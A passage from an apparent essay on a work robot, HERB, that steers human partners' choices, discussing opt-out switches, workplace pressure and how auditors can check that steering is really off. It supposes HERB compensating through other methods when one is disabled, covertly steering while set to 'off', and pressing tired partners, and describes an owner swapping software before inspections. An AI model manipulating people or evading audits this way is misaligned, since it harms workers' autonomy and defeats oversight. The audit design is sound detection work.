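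Asking the partner again may not help either. Carroll and colleagues describe how preferences can become locked in: once Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories every time the designers check what he wants. Sessions without steering, like those in the advance agreement, don't return the partner to how they were when they started the job. HERB could help by resisting the turn it prefers until the partner's old one feels natural. That would be steering too, so the partner would have to ask for it.

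Opting out can also put the partner at a disadvantage. With a partner whose α is 0.4, the first table is worth about 0.87 if HERB steers and 0.80 if it follows. But once a steered partner has switched, every later table is worth 1, while a partner who opted out at the start may stay at 0.80. A supervisor who ranks workers by output will see that partner performing 20% worse. The owner can set separate targets for the two settings, or explain the sensor so that the partner turns the better way without being steered.

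The supervisor might also see a worker who turns steering off as difficult, which adds to the pressure on workers to agree. One remedy is to turn steering off for everyone in some randomly chosen sessions, so that a single session without it doesn't show that the person opted out. This hides the choice for only a day or two, and someone whose HERB hasn't steered for three weeks will stand out unless many colleagues have also opted out.

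### One switch or several

Many partners will object to only part of what HERB does. Someone might welcome spoken directions, tolerate a refusal and hate the tests. If a single switch turns everything off, they have to give up the directions to avoid the tests, so they may put up with the tests.

Separate switches for each method solve this but leave HERB free to compensate. If the partner turns off HERB's refusals, a planner with the same goal may give directions twice as often. Opting out of an aim is more powerful, because "don't try to change my pace" rules out stalling, hints, and anything else HERB might learn to use for that purpose. But HERB's compliance is harder to verify. An engineer can disable the code for refusals, whereas a change in pace could come from many small movements that nobody has labeled as a method.

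Finer controls on social media have had mixed results. One user interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* thought that marking many similar posts as "not interested" made the feed more diverse, but others found that platforms responded slowly or not at all. Few people change optional settings, so a long menu would probably help only a few keen partners. HERB needs one switch that stops all steering, a separate switch for tests, and a way for partners to rule out an aim by telling the safety representative. When a partner refuses one method, HERB should also have to keep its use of the others at the previous level, or the partner will just get more of those.

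### Checking that "off" is off

The partner can't tell just from working with HERB whether the opt-out switch works. A HERB that steers a little less often may seem the same for weeks as one that has stopped steering, so someone else has to check.

Social media audits show how such a check can miss what matters. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors used methods from financial auditing, which mostly establish that a control exists and works as documented on the day of the inspection. These methods suit financial records better than a system that keeps adapting to its users. The auditors may also depend financially on the companies they audit.

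A company's own explanations are not enough either. Solarova and colleagues cite research which found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. HERB's logs should therefore record data on its actions, such as positions, forces and times, as well as its software's explanations for them.

Solarova and colleagues recommend testing how platforms respond to simulated users. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) did this with TikTok accounts over ten days, collecting 7,095 videos, 1,346 of which contained advertising. To measure profiling, the researchers took the share of ads that matched an account's interests and subtracted the share of ads on the same topics shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. Without the subtraction, an ad shown to everyone would count as evidence of profiling.

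An auditor could test HERB with two mechanical partners. On each of twenty tables, one gives in immediately and the other holds out three times. On the next table, both make the same first move. If "off" means following the partner or an announced policy, HERB should now treat both partners the same, since neither policy uses an estimate of α. If HERB holds out longer against the partner that used to give in, it is still adapting its pressure to the partner.

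This test takes little effort, and the auditor can repeat it after every software update. But a robot that can tell a machine from a person could pass it and still steer people, so the auditor also needs comparison runs with human partners. Some new partners would work with the owner's HERB set to "off", and others with a copy of the baseline agent that the auditor has inspected. Suppose "off" should mean the announced policy, under which 40% of partners switch on the first table, but the steering is secretly still on and 78% switch. With about 22 people in each group, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting this. Cheating is harder to detect if the owner chooses the weakest meaning of "off", which is to ignore later learning. The gap then shrinks to 14 points, and the auditor needs about 150 people per group for the same chance.

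An auditor can use the logs to check whether HERB follows the disclosed strategy when the steering is on. The auditor recalculates α from the partner's recorded choices and works out when HERB would have refused under the disclosed rule. The safety representative supplies a sealed list of which disagreements were tests. If HERB refused seven times in a session, and the rule explains four refusals and the list explains two, one is unexplained. A single unexplained refusal could be a sensor error, but thirty over thirty sessions, mostly near the end of a shift, would suggest that HERB has learned to insist when its partner is tired.

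This calculation covers only refusals, so the auditor also needs the broader comparison with the baseline agent to catch anything like the delay that changed Ben's mind. The safety representative should choose the auditor and the dates, because an owner who knows the inspection date can load a different version of the software for that day.
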